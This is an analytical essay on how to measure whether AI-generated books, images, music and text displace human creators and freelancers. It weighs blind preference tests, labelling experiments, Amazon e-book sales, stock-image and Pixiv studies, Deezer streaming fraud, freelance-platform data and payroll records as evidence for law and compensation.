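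The results on spending conflict. The economist Abel and his colleague Johnson had an AI tool write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, then paid more than 650 people $3.50 each to read and assess it (Bowdoin College, *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, 2025). They told only half of the participants that AI had written it. That half rated the story lower, but spent as long reading it as the others and were willing to give up as much money and work to finish it. This was true even of the 36 per cent of participants who said they valued human writing more.

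In Mandel and Imas's art auctions, by contrast, people consistently paid less for art that they believed involved AI, and even slight AI involvement lowered its value sharply, according to McGurk and Khachaturov's *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026). One plausible reason for the difference is that someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, whereas someone who buys an artwork is partly buying a connection with its maker. McGurk and Khachaturov expect this premium for human work to grow, but acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically documented demand for human-made goods rising with their price.

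### Judgments under an AI label

Researchers measure the effect of a label by keeping the work the same and changing only what people believe about its origin. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points towards the passages they believed a human had written. In an earlier experiment with 565 people, described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), participants liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful and meaningful, when they were labelled as AI-made.

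The penalty for an AI label varies. The label made listeners like classical excerpts less but had no consistent effect on electronic music, according to *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of such experiments. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect on 254 people's ratings of short fiction. The averages were 4.72 for stories labeled as human, 4.52 for stories labeled as AI and 4.37 for unlabeled stories. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the 0.20 gap between the human and AI labels is roughly 0.4, so the experiment could easily have missed a real penalty.

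Software is an unreliable replacement for human judges here too. Haverals found that AI models shifted their choices by 34.3 points in favour of text labelled as human-written, two and a half times as much as people did. In Ferstler's translation test, where the software had no labels, all the automated measures favoured the AI translations over the ones readers preferred.

Preference tests used as a basis for law should give participants the same information about a work's origin that buyers have in the market. A publisher that generates a cover knows that AI made it, so a test of whether AI replaces illustrators should tell publishers the origin of each image. Readers of AI novels on Amazon usually aren't told, so an unlabelled test is closer to their market, and labelling the AI books would probably lead the test to understate the sales that human novelists lose.

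Opposition to AI does little to protect human artists when AI work is sold unlabelled. In the blog test, 47 per cent of the people with the most negative opinion of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people named an AI picture that they believed was human. In Deezer's survey, 40 per cent of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music, but they can do that only if they recognise it.

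Mentioning AI can distort people's choices even in an unlabelled test. Participants in one experiment trusted Airbnb profiles less when they thought AI had written them, but only if they believed the set included both human and AI profiles, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Someone trying to spot AI novels is probably warier than someone choosing a novel for pleasure. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by having readers choose between passages without telling them that either came from AI.

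A disclosure law would make a labelled test more appropriate than a blind one. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts might accept AI training as fair use if the output carries a prominent label, assuming that readers who know it is AI-generated will be less likely to choose it. They acknowledge that their blind test cannot show this, and that low prices could keep readers buying AI output anyway. Abel's experiment gives another reason to doubt the assumption.

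Incomplete labelling could even help the AI works left unlabelled. Research has found that when only some news items carry warnings, people trust the rest more. If 70 of 100 AI novels had labels, readers might be more likely than they are now to think the other 30 were written by people. An experiment on a proposed disclosure law should therefore include some unlabelled AI books, in the proportion officials expect under the law.

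### From an excerpt to a book, an author or a concert

A novel is more than 200 times as long as the passages in the imitation experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a writer must sustain the same voice and quality over a whole book as in a short passage, and that people can already assemble longer works from AI passages. Readers of 41 AI-generated books on *AutoFiction*, a research platform, found interesting ideas and descriptions, but also repetition, weak dialogue and poor coherence over long stretches. They knew that AI had written the books, which may have made them harsher.

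Excerpts can mislead partly because quality is uneven. Ferstler's readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 41.7 per cent of the AI passages and 11.9 per cent of the human ones. Someone who read a single good passage might prefer AI, but would find the bad ones by reading on. Even so, readers chose the human version in only 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, a margin that could be due to chance. The share of short passages on which they preferred AI ranged from 4 per cent for one novel to 88 per cent for another, so an average for all novels would be a poor guide to any one translator's losses.

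AI authorship may be harder to disguise in a story's plot than in its prose. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories that people and five AI models wrote from more than 10,000 prompts. Even after the stories were edited for style, software could tell the human ones from the AI ones by their narrative choices, and the AI stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. Readers might enjoy one such story but tire of the tenth, and comparing two passages would not reveal this. All of these tests used models older than the best available in late 2026, so their findings on AI's weaknesses may be out of date.

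Some readers can now get fiction from AI without switching to a finished AI book. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studied 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that more than a third involved generating fiction, including role-play and fan fiction, though a small group of heavy users dominated this use. Some users asked repeatedly for variations on the same story. These users might read fewer novels even if they would never choose an AI novel over a human one in a blind test.

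The experiment is weaker evidence that AI can substitute for known authors. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria doubted that AI would take many sales from famous writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that readers preferred AI imitations of authors whose market value lies in their distinctive voices. But nobody in the experiment saw an author's name on a cover or had to choose between an imitation and the author's next novel. The experiment is much better evidence about writers who imitate for a living, such as a ghostwriter hired to continue a dead novelist's series. The 28 writers did almost exactly that job, and readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's work to theirs.

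Recorded music may be easier for AI to replace than live performance. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs and album art are AI-generated, gained more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, according to *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, which calls one of its songs an adequate soundtrack for a road trip. *Moral echoes* describes how much of a concert's appeal can come from a feeling of human connection, which a blind test removes. Suppose a singer earns $20,000 a year from streaming and $30,000 from concerts. If listeners in a blind test prefer AI recordings, that is evidence about the $20,000, but it bears on the $30,000 only to the extent that people discover her concerts through her recordings.

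### Surveys in trademark cases

US courts have long used consumer surveys in trademark disputes, usually to test whether buyers would be confused about who makes a product. Judges look first at whether the survey reached the right people, which ordinarily means a representative sample of likely buyers of the defendant's product. The survey should show the product much as shoppers would see it and avoid leading questions. Ideally, neither the participants nor the interviewers know who is paying for it.

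A good survey also needs a control group. Suppose 40 per cent of people who see a new soft drink with a disputed name think that a famous company makes it. Some may think so only because that company makes so many drinks. A second group sees a similar drink without the disputed name. If 25 per cent of this group also name the famous company, the disputed name accounts for only 15 points of the confusion. Courts have often treated a net figure of around 15 per cent or more as support for a claim, and one below 10 per cent as evidence against it, though there is no fixed rule. Judges often admit a flawed survey and give it less weight, but they may exclude one just because it lacks a control group.

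By these standards, the Deezer survey is strong on sampling, because Ipsos set quotas to match each country's population. It would be weaker in a case about lost music sales, since only 6,791 of the 9,000 participants used music streaming. Deezer's announcement also describes no control group. A control group matters because if 60 per cent of listeners call an AI track AI, and 55 per cent of a second group say the same of a comparable human track, the difference is only 5 points. The New York Times quiz had an enormous number of participants, but they selected themselves.

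A survey measuring substitution would need a control group that is not offered AI work. Researchers could show 400 romance readers an online shop that sells human and AI novels, with the usual covers, prices and labels, and show another 400 the same shop without the AI novels. Suppose 280 people in the second group buy a human novel, while in the first group 220 buy a human novel and 100 buy an AI one. Human novelists have then lost 60 sales to AI, so 60 per cent of the AI sales replaced a human one and the rest were extra. A blind preference test cannot produce this figure because it doesn't give people the option of buying nothing.

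Results from the shop would be more reliable if participants spent real money and kept the books. They would still cover only one visit, and a reader who enjoyed an AI novel might later buy five more, while one who felt cheated might go back to authors she knows.

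## Sales data for books, images, music and news

Sales records cover years of purchases, which a test shop cannot do. They also come from markets where thousands of AI works have gone on sale at once, a condition no blind test has reproduced. The most detailed records so far are for novels on Amazon.

### Self-published novels on Amazon

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,419 e-books published between January 2023 and March 2026 in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. Nearly all were self-published. The researchers drew the books at random within each genre, leaving out titles that had never ranked in Amazon's top 1.5 million. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales, prices and Amazon sales ranks up to the end of June 2026. Three of the four researchers had also run the imitation experiment.

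The books carried no disclosure about whether they contained AI text, so the researchers ran the full text of each one through the detector Pangram. The study counts a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram labelled more than 25 per cent of its passages as anything other than human-written. Pangram caught few fine-tuned models in the imitation experiment, so the study may have missed some AI novels.

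The table covers each book's launch window, meaning any pre-orders and roughly its first 90 days on sale.

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On these figures, a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. But the table averages over more than three years, during which AI books' share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. A few sold extremely well. The most successful earned $643,000 in its first year from 80,431 copies, or about $8 a copy.

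The choice of a 25 per cent cutoff affects AI books' share of launch revenue, which was 15.2 per cent with a cutoff of 10 per cent and 7.1 per cent with a cutoff of 50 per cent. A levy that began when AI books reached a tenth of revenue would apply if the law set the cutoff at 30 per cent (10.2 per cent of revenue) but not at 40 per cent (8.6 per cent).

### Did human authors earn less?

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This evidence is weakened by the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter of 2023, but by 2026 most were old titles that may have sold only a few copies.

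Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. In the first quarter, the 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth quarter, the 1,300 books released so far earn $340,000. The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue 3.4-fold, so revenue per book has fallen by 74 per cent, even though nobody used AI and no author was worse off.

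The study's launch-window figures avoid this problem by comparing books released in 2023 with books released in 2025 over the same period after release. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when only books with no AI text were counted. The second result matters more because a mass of AI books with low sales would pull down the overall average without harming anyone.

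Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational, meaning they cannot establish cause. Readers may have bought fewer novels or spent less on each for other reasons, and more people may have started publishing without AI. The kinds of authors who avoid AI may also have changed. If two of ten authors earn $10,000 a book and the rest earn $1,000, the average is $2,800. If those two start using AI, the average for books without AI falls to $1,000, although nobody has lost any money.

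That last explanation is probably not the main one, because other research on Amazon finds that less successful authors are more likely to adopt AI, which would raise the average for books without it. A bigger problem for the dilution theory is that launch revenue per book rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, even though AI books were already spreading, and fell only afterwards.

The differences between genres provide some evidence that AI was responsible. A general fall in demand for fiction would presumably have affected every genre, but launch revenue for books with no AI text rose by 35 per cent in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the group where AI text appeared latest and was least common. But this is only one group of genres, and fantasy could have become more popular for unrelated reasons.

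Books with no AI text held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63 per cent in those with the most. Part of this difference would appear even if readers chose at random, because AI books would fill more of the 25 places as they became more common. The rankings cover only books in the sample, so they are not Amazon's bestseller lists.

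Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets readers borrow books for a monthly fee. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text, but this lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with more titles on the service. This fits the dilution theory, since a subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author. However, the comparison covers only a few genres, and the sales data do not separate borrowing from buying.

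The study is strong evidence that AI books have won a substantial share of this market, and reasonable evidence that launch revenue fell for books written without AI. It is much weaker evidence that AI books caused that fall, and it does not estimate how many buyers of AI novels would otherwise have bought one written by a person.

For a copyright claim, authors would also need to link their losses to copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of each book made up of rare expressions, meaning phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Among the 50 highest-earning books in each group, these phrases made up 45.0 per cent of the text in AI books and 37.7 per cent in books with no AI text. The average for prize-winning and shortlisted literary fiction was 19.1 per cent. Much of the overlap may be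 genre convention, since human genre writers also reuse far more of these phrases than literary novelists do. The measure also cannot identify copying from any particular book.

### More books, and slightly happier readers

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, are less pessimistic about authors. They counted new English-language e-books in all 30 Amazon categories, including non-fiction, and found that releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through the detector Pangram and counted a book as AI if it found any AI text. The AI share rose to 30 per cent in 2023 and passed 60 per cent during 2025.

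Reimers and Waldfogel did not have sales figures, so they used the number of customer ratings, which they found closely correlated with sales. Because newer books have had less time to collect ratings, they projected each book's total to six years after release. AI books had about 61 per cent fewer projected ratings than human books in the same category and month. Most of this gap came from differences between authors, as a little over a third of it remained when they compared books by the same author.

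They also found that the number of human-written books and the attention those books received stayed roughly stable. Both this finding and the falling launch revenue in the other study could be right, although they seem to conflict. If human authors cut their prices to compete, they could keep the same number of readers and earn less. Self-published genre fiction may also have suffered more than the average of 30 categories.

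Authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since 2024. The latest version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, adds that these authors' output of books without AI remained stable, so the extra titles contained AI text. This should reassure anyone worried that authors would stop writing, but it does not rebut a claim for lost income, because an author can write as many books as before and earn less from each.

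Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they estimate that AI books raised it by about 7 per cent for 2025 releases. In the first version, four months earlier, they put the possible long-run gain at a quarter to a half, using a method that did not separate AI books from human ones. They call the gain modest in the latest abstract.

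The 7 per cent gain depends on how readily readers swap one book for another instead of reading more. Reimers and Waldfogel took this rate of substitution from their earlier research on books and did not estimate it for AI. The gain is 3.2 per cent if readers swap books more readily and 9.8 per cent if they do so less readily. A court deciding whether AI novels replace human ones could not rely on this calculation, because it assumes a rate of substitution instead of measuring one for AI books.

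### Displacement by quality and by volume

AI work can displace human work by quality, when buyers like it at least as much for the price, or by volume, when there is so much of it that it wins sales even if buyers like most of it less. A writer known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. Each title sold only about 250 copies on average, but many novelists would be pleased with the total.

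A blind preference test can detect displacement by quality but not by volume. Suppose readers of one genre buy 10,000 copies of new novels a year, spread evenly over 100 human-written titles. AI then adds 400 titles, each a quarter as likely to be chosen as a human title. In a blind comparison of one human novel and one AI novel, readers prefer the human novel 80 per cent of the time. But the 400 AI titles together attract as many buyers as the 100 human ones, so human authors lose half their sales. If AI had added only 40 titles, human authors would have lost about 9 per cent of their sales, and the blind test would still have given 80 per cent.

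The example assumes that readers buy the same number of novels as before and are equally likely to come across any title. If cheap AI novels lead people to read more, human authors lose less. If the shop hides most AI titles, human authors may lose almost nothing. The harm therefore depends heavily on how a platform ranks and recommends works, which is unrelated to how well the AI writes.

Limits on uploads could reduce the displacement caused by the volume of AI output. Amazon already limits how many books an author may upload in a day, but a daily limit would hardly affect the most prolific AI users in the study of novels, who released dozens of books a year.

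### Stock images before and after AI

In December 2022 a large stock image marketplace announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, but for legal reasons it continued to ban AI images of real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses brand names, such as Starbucks, as a control group for ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball". The study covers about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change in the ordinary terms is due to AI. This method, difference-in-differences, makes the study much stronger evidence of cause than the book studies.

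The latest results, in Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, show that total sales rose by 82 per cent, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent and the number of active artists working without AI fell by 29 per cent. The price of an image did not depend on how the artist had made it, so AI images did not gain sales by being cheaper. Buyers could also see the AI labels, which suggests that labelling alone would not protect human artists, at least when they sell to businesses.

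These figures give a rough estimate of how many AI sales replaced human ones. For every 100 images the marketplace would have sold without the change, it sold 182 with it, of which 72 were human images and 110 were AI images. Human artists lost 28 sales, so about a quarter of the AI sales replaced a human one and the rest were additional. A levy that counted every AI image sold as a lost human sale would overstate the artists' loss almost fourfold.

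The estimate is uncertain. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether someone had ever bought an image, not individual sales. Subscribers pay for a set number of images a month, so some of the additional sales may come from people using more of their allowance without spending more. If artists moved from ordinary subjects to brands, the control group would have gained from AI, and the study would overstate the harm. The results have also changed considerably between versions. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam put the rise in total sales at 39 per cent, less than half the current figure.

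Artists may lose viewers before they lose sales. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after the company behind NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022. The next month, AI images made up about 22 per cent of illustration posts but only 4 per cent of comics, because the generator could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out the few who had adopted AI.

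Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists, and by 14.3 per cent among illustrators who linked to commercial sites such as paid subscription pages. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, and uploads based on franchises such as Pokémon fell more if the franchise attracted more AI images. Both findings suggest that competition was at least part of the cause. Some illustrators may also have left in protest or for fear that AI companies would train on their work. Illustrators on Pixiv use free posts to attract paying subscribers, but Kim and colleagues had no data on income.

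*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), an earlier study of a different market, found that artists can gain. It examined orders for images after someone leaked an advanced image generator. Average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, mainly because more people ordered cheap images for personal use. Existing creators kept most of the market. The results most likely differ from those on Pixiv because these artists could use AI to fill more orders, whereas fewer than 0.5 per cent of established Pixiv artists adopted it. A regulator that measured only sales of images made without AI would record a loss when an artist switched to AI and earned more.

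### Music uploads, plays and fraud

Music is the clearest case of AI works appearing in large numbers but so far attracting few listeners, at least on the streaming service Deezer. In January 2025 Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

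Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically the work of bots that play a track repeatedly to earn royalties. The rate for its whole catalogue was 8 per cent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If AI tracks have 3 per cent of plays and 85 per cent of these are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up about 0.45 per cent of all plays. The true share could be somewhat higher, because 85 per cent is Deezer's upper figure.

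Fraud can take money from musicians even if no listener prefers AI music. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, points out that every fraudulent payment leaves less in the shared royalty pool. Suppose a service divides €10 million among a billion genuine plays, and a fraudster adds 20 million undetected bot plays. The fraudster then receives about €196,000 that would have gone to others. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from royalty payments. A law to compensate musicians for substitution should probably exclude such plays too and leave them to anti-fraud rules.

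The low share of plays may partly reflect Deezer's own policies. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists when it detects them, so users are less likely to come across them. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that AI tracks made up about 44 per cent of daily uploads to Deezer in spring 2026 without a sustained rise in listening. Other services may have very different figures.

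Deezer reports that more than 53,000 people joined it from other streaming services in October 2026, and that nearly 57 per cent of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In its latest survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. AI music therefore evidently reaches many listeners without their knowledge. But the 57 per cent includes anyone with even one AI track among 500, so it is weak evidence of how much human music people have stopped playing. Deezer also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to AI music, because it sells technology for detecting it.

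### Visits to news and reference sites

Researchers can use browsing data to test news publishers' complaint that AI answers replace visits to their sites. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, published an analysis of the web pages that 900 American adults visited that March. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of the visits with a summary.

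About 18 per cent of the searches produced a summary. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced total clicks by about 7 per cent. But Google showed them more often for searches phrased as questions, many of which people could probably have answered from the results page even without a summary. The true effect that month may therefore have been smaller, though it would have grown since if Google now shows summaries more often.

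The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human visits to its pages had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in a year. It had corrected its figures for May and June, which bots disguised as people had inflated. The foundation blamed both AI answers and people increasingly looking for information on social media, but its figures cannot show how much of the fall each caused.

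Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the programming site Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the others. This is good evidence that people used ChatGPT instead of asking one another. The finding may not apply to newspapers, because a chatbot can answer many programming questions from its training data but needs a source for recent news.

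### The data a regulator would need

Researchers have had to work around missing data, for example by counting ratings instead of sales. The companies that run these markets already have better records.

| Market | Records a regulator would need | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| E-books | Purchases and borrowing by title, authors' AI disclosures, the account behind each pen name | Amazon |
| Stock images | Every sale, with its date, AI label and payment to the artist | Image marketplaces |
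| Music | Plays by track, AI labels and plays excluded as fraudulent | Streaming services |
| News and reference | Visits by source, and searches with and without AI answers | Publishers and site owners; search and AI companies |

Amazon is especially important because it has more than two-thirds of the global e-book market. It requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to it but does not pass this information on to customers. Public registers are a poor alternative. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the number of new ISBNs, the identification numbers for books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, while releases on Amazon were rising quickly.

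Private data can also be hard to check. A publisher supplied the sales records for the study of novels under an agreement that forbids making them public. The researchers have published their code and offer the combined figures on request, but an AI company facing a large claim would also want the daily records. It could fairly point out that publishers have an interest in the result. A court could order the publisher to show the daily records to the company's experts in confidence.

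The most useful evidence would come from running the online shop experiment on real customers, which only a platform can do. Amazon could hide AI-written novels from a randomly chosen tenth of its customers for six months and compare their spending on human-written novels with everyone else's. Amazon has little reason to volunteer for this, so a legislature would probably have to require it.

Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from their search results by the end of 2026. For this setting to show how far AI music replaces human music in people's listening, Deezer would have to choose at random who starts with it on, because the people who dislike AI music most are the most likely to switch it on themselves. The experiment would still only measure how people listen to music that is already available, and would miss any songs that musicians never recorded because they expected AI to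 take their audience.

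## Data on hiring, spending and layoffs

Sales records omit work that nobody commissioned. Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork come closer to capturing it because they record the jobs clients offer. Clients buy one logo or one translation at a time and can stop whenever they like. Xiang Hui and colleagues, who studied Upwork, write for Brookings that employment contracts adjust more slowly and cover a mixture of tasks, only some of which AI can do. Freelancers may therefore lose work to AI well before official employment figures change.

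### Freelance jobs since ChatGPT

*Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, compared demand for different kinds of work on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. The data cover 1.4 million posts between July 2021 and July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The paper's 2024 draft also reports a 17 per cent fall in posts for image work after image generators came out, the figure most relevant to an illustrator's case.

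These are relative falls. If writing posts fell from 1,000 to 870 while manual posts rose from 1,000 to 1,100, the relative fall would be 21 per cent, although writing posts had fallen by only 13 per cent. The comparison also removes only what affected all freelancing equally. If rising interest rates reduced demand for writing more than for manual work, they could explain some of the 21 per cent, as they could explain some of the fall in UK job postings.

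Liu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, also found less demand and fewer transactions in text and programming work. Their estimates of lost earnings are smaller when they include every freelancer on the platform, because most had no earnings before ChatGPT that they could lose. A compensation scheme would also have to choose whether to average losses over all registered freelancers or only those who had been earning. If 200 of 1,000 registered freelancers had been earning money and each lost $1,000, the average loss would be $1,000 among those 200 and $200 across all 1,000.

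A good record does not seem to have protected freelancers. Hui told INFORMS, in *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, that for every 1 per cent more a freelancer had earned in the past, monthly income fell by a further 1.7 per cent after the AI tools appeared. That rate cannot hold over large differences, since someone who had earned 60 per cent more would lose her whole income. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In contrast, Judge Chhabria expected the best-known novelists to be the safest.

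In *AI and Jobs* (2023), Qiao and colleagues found that freelancers completed fewer jobs in markets where AI mainly displaced people, but web developers completed more work and earned more on average, as the 2025 review *AI and jobs* notes. This fits OpenAI's estimate that demand for software is unusually elastic. The platform limited data retrieval, so Qiao and colleagues could not collect all the job posts for web development or translation, or measure total demand in either trade.

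More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is less rigorous. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) sorted 63 kinds of work on Upwork by how much people use ChatGPT for the same activity. In 43 of them, heavy ChatGPT use went with a falling share of the marketplace, or light use with a rising share. If ChatGPT use and changes in share were unrelated and each category were a coin toss, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. But a category can lose share and still grow. If its share fell from 10 to 9 per cent while the marketplace grew from $100 million to $120 million, its value would rise from $10 million to $10.8 million.

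Counts of jobs can also miss a fall in pay. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Clients who use the same tools know how long the work now takes and expect to pay accordingly. If a ten-hour, $200 job now takes four hours and the client offers $80, the platform still records one job, but the freelancer loses $120 unless she can fill the other six hours with paid work.

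### Company spending on freelancers and AI

*Payrolls to Prompts* uses spending data from firms that hire freelancers. Its author, Ryan Stevens, works for Ramp, which handles other firms' card payments and bills and can therefore see what they buy. He followed firms that had paid a freelance marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Across the firms in the data, freelance marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that had paid freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later.

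To estimate a rate of substitution, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelance marketplaces with firms that had relied on them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. He concludes that the heaviest users spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelancers, while the next-heaviest group spent an extra $0.30. He thinks the true figure lies within this tenfold range.

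Even the lower figure is uncertain. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents. Stevens describes the saving as 20 to 25 times, which fits four or five cents, but three cents would mean a saving of 33 times.

A larger problem is that the method counts only the difference in AI spending between the two groups. If light users of freelancers raised AI's share of their spending by 2.5 points and heavy users by 3.3, the method would treat only the 0.8-point difference as the cost of replacing freelancers. Some of the remaining AI spending may also have replaced freelancers, so replacing a dollar of freelance work with AI could cost much more than three cents.

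Part of the fall in freelance spending would probably have happened without AI. A firm that hired freelancers for one big project in spring 2022 would be counted among the heaviest users of freelancers, then spend less once the project ended. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users were already spending significantly more in late 2021 than in the months he uses as a baseline, so their spending may have started to fall before ChatGPT. He also could not tell whether firms hired staff to do the work instead.

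Stevens warns that his result does not show a fall in total demand for labour, since firms may need more people to install and maintain AI systems than the number of freelancers they stop hiring. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), which also used Ramp's data, linked AI spending at 21,559 US firms to employee numbers compiled from online professional profiles. Over the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent most per employee on AI had 10.2 per cent more staff, and 12 per cent more entry-level staff, than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. The study detected no change among adopters that spent less.

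Firms that adopted AI were already larger and growing faster, and a firm may buy AI because it is about to expand. Kharazian and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing early adopters with later ones, but cannot remove it. Their figures also leave out effects on other firms. If a design studio with AI hires two people after winning clients from a rival that then dismisses three, a study of the first studio records only a gain. Both Ramp studies could be right about the same company if it dropped its freelance illustrators and hired engineers, since its employment would rise even though the illustrators lost work.

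### Young workers in US payroll records

The most widely discussed evidence on employees comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so the researchers see no sign of widespread displacement.

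Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so the study puts young workers' employment in exposed jobs 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The gap was 15 per cent in data from July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

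The 19 per cent is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people work in each group, and ten who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead. Employment in exposed jobs is then 18 per cent lower than in other jobs (90 against 110), although just as many young people are working. In the ADP records, total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 per cent. A count of lost jobs would not include a trainee copywriter who ends up working in a warehouse, though she may well have been harmed.

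The fall also came from employers hiring fewer young people. Departures did not increase, and base pay hardly changed. A law that applies only to layoffs would have covered almost none of it.

Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that they cannot yet answer the question definitively. They estimate a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, but it halves when they adjust for the share of workers with college degrees. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes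 part of AI's effect.

The gap is also smaller in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, where it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 23 and 21 points, but disagree for education, health and public administration. A trigger based on this gap could therefore be met in one dataset but not the other.

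### Interest rates and earlier recessions

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) uses government records that cover most employers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell by 12 per cent over the next ten quarters. Their hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because fewer of them were employed. For example, 16 hires among 80 workers is the same rate as 20 among 100. A legal duty tied to the hiring rate would therefore have lapsed while young people's employment was still down.

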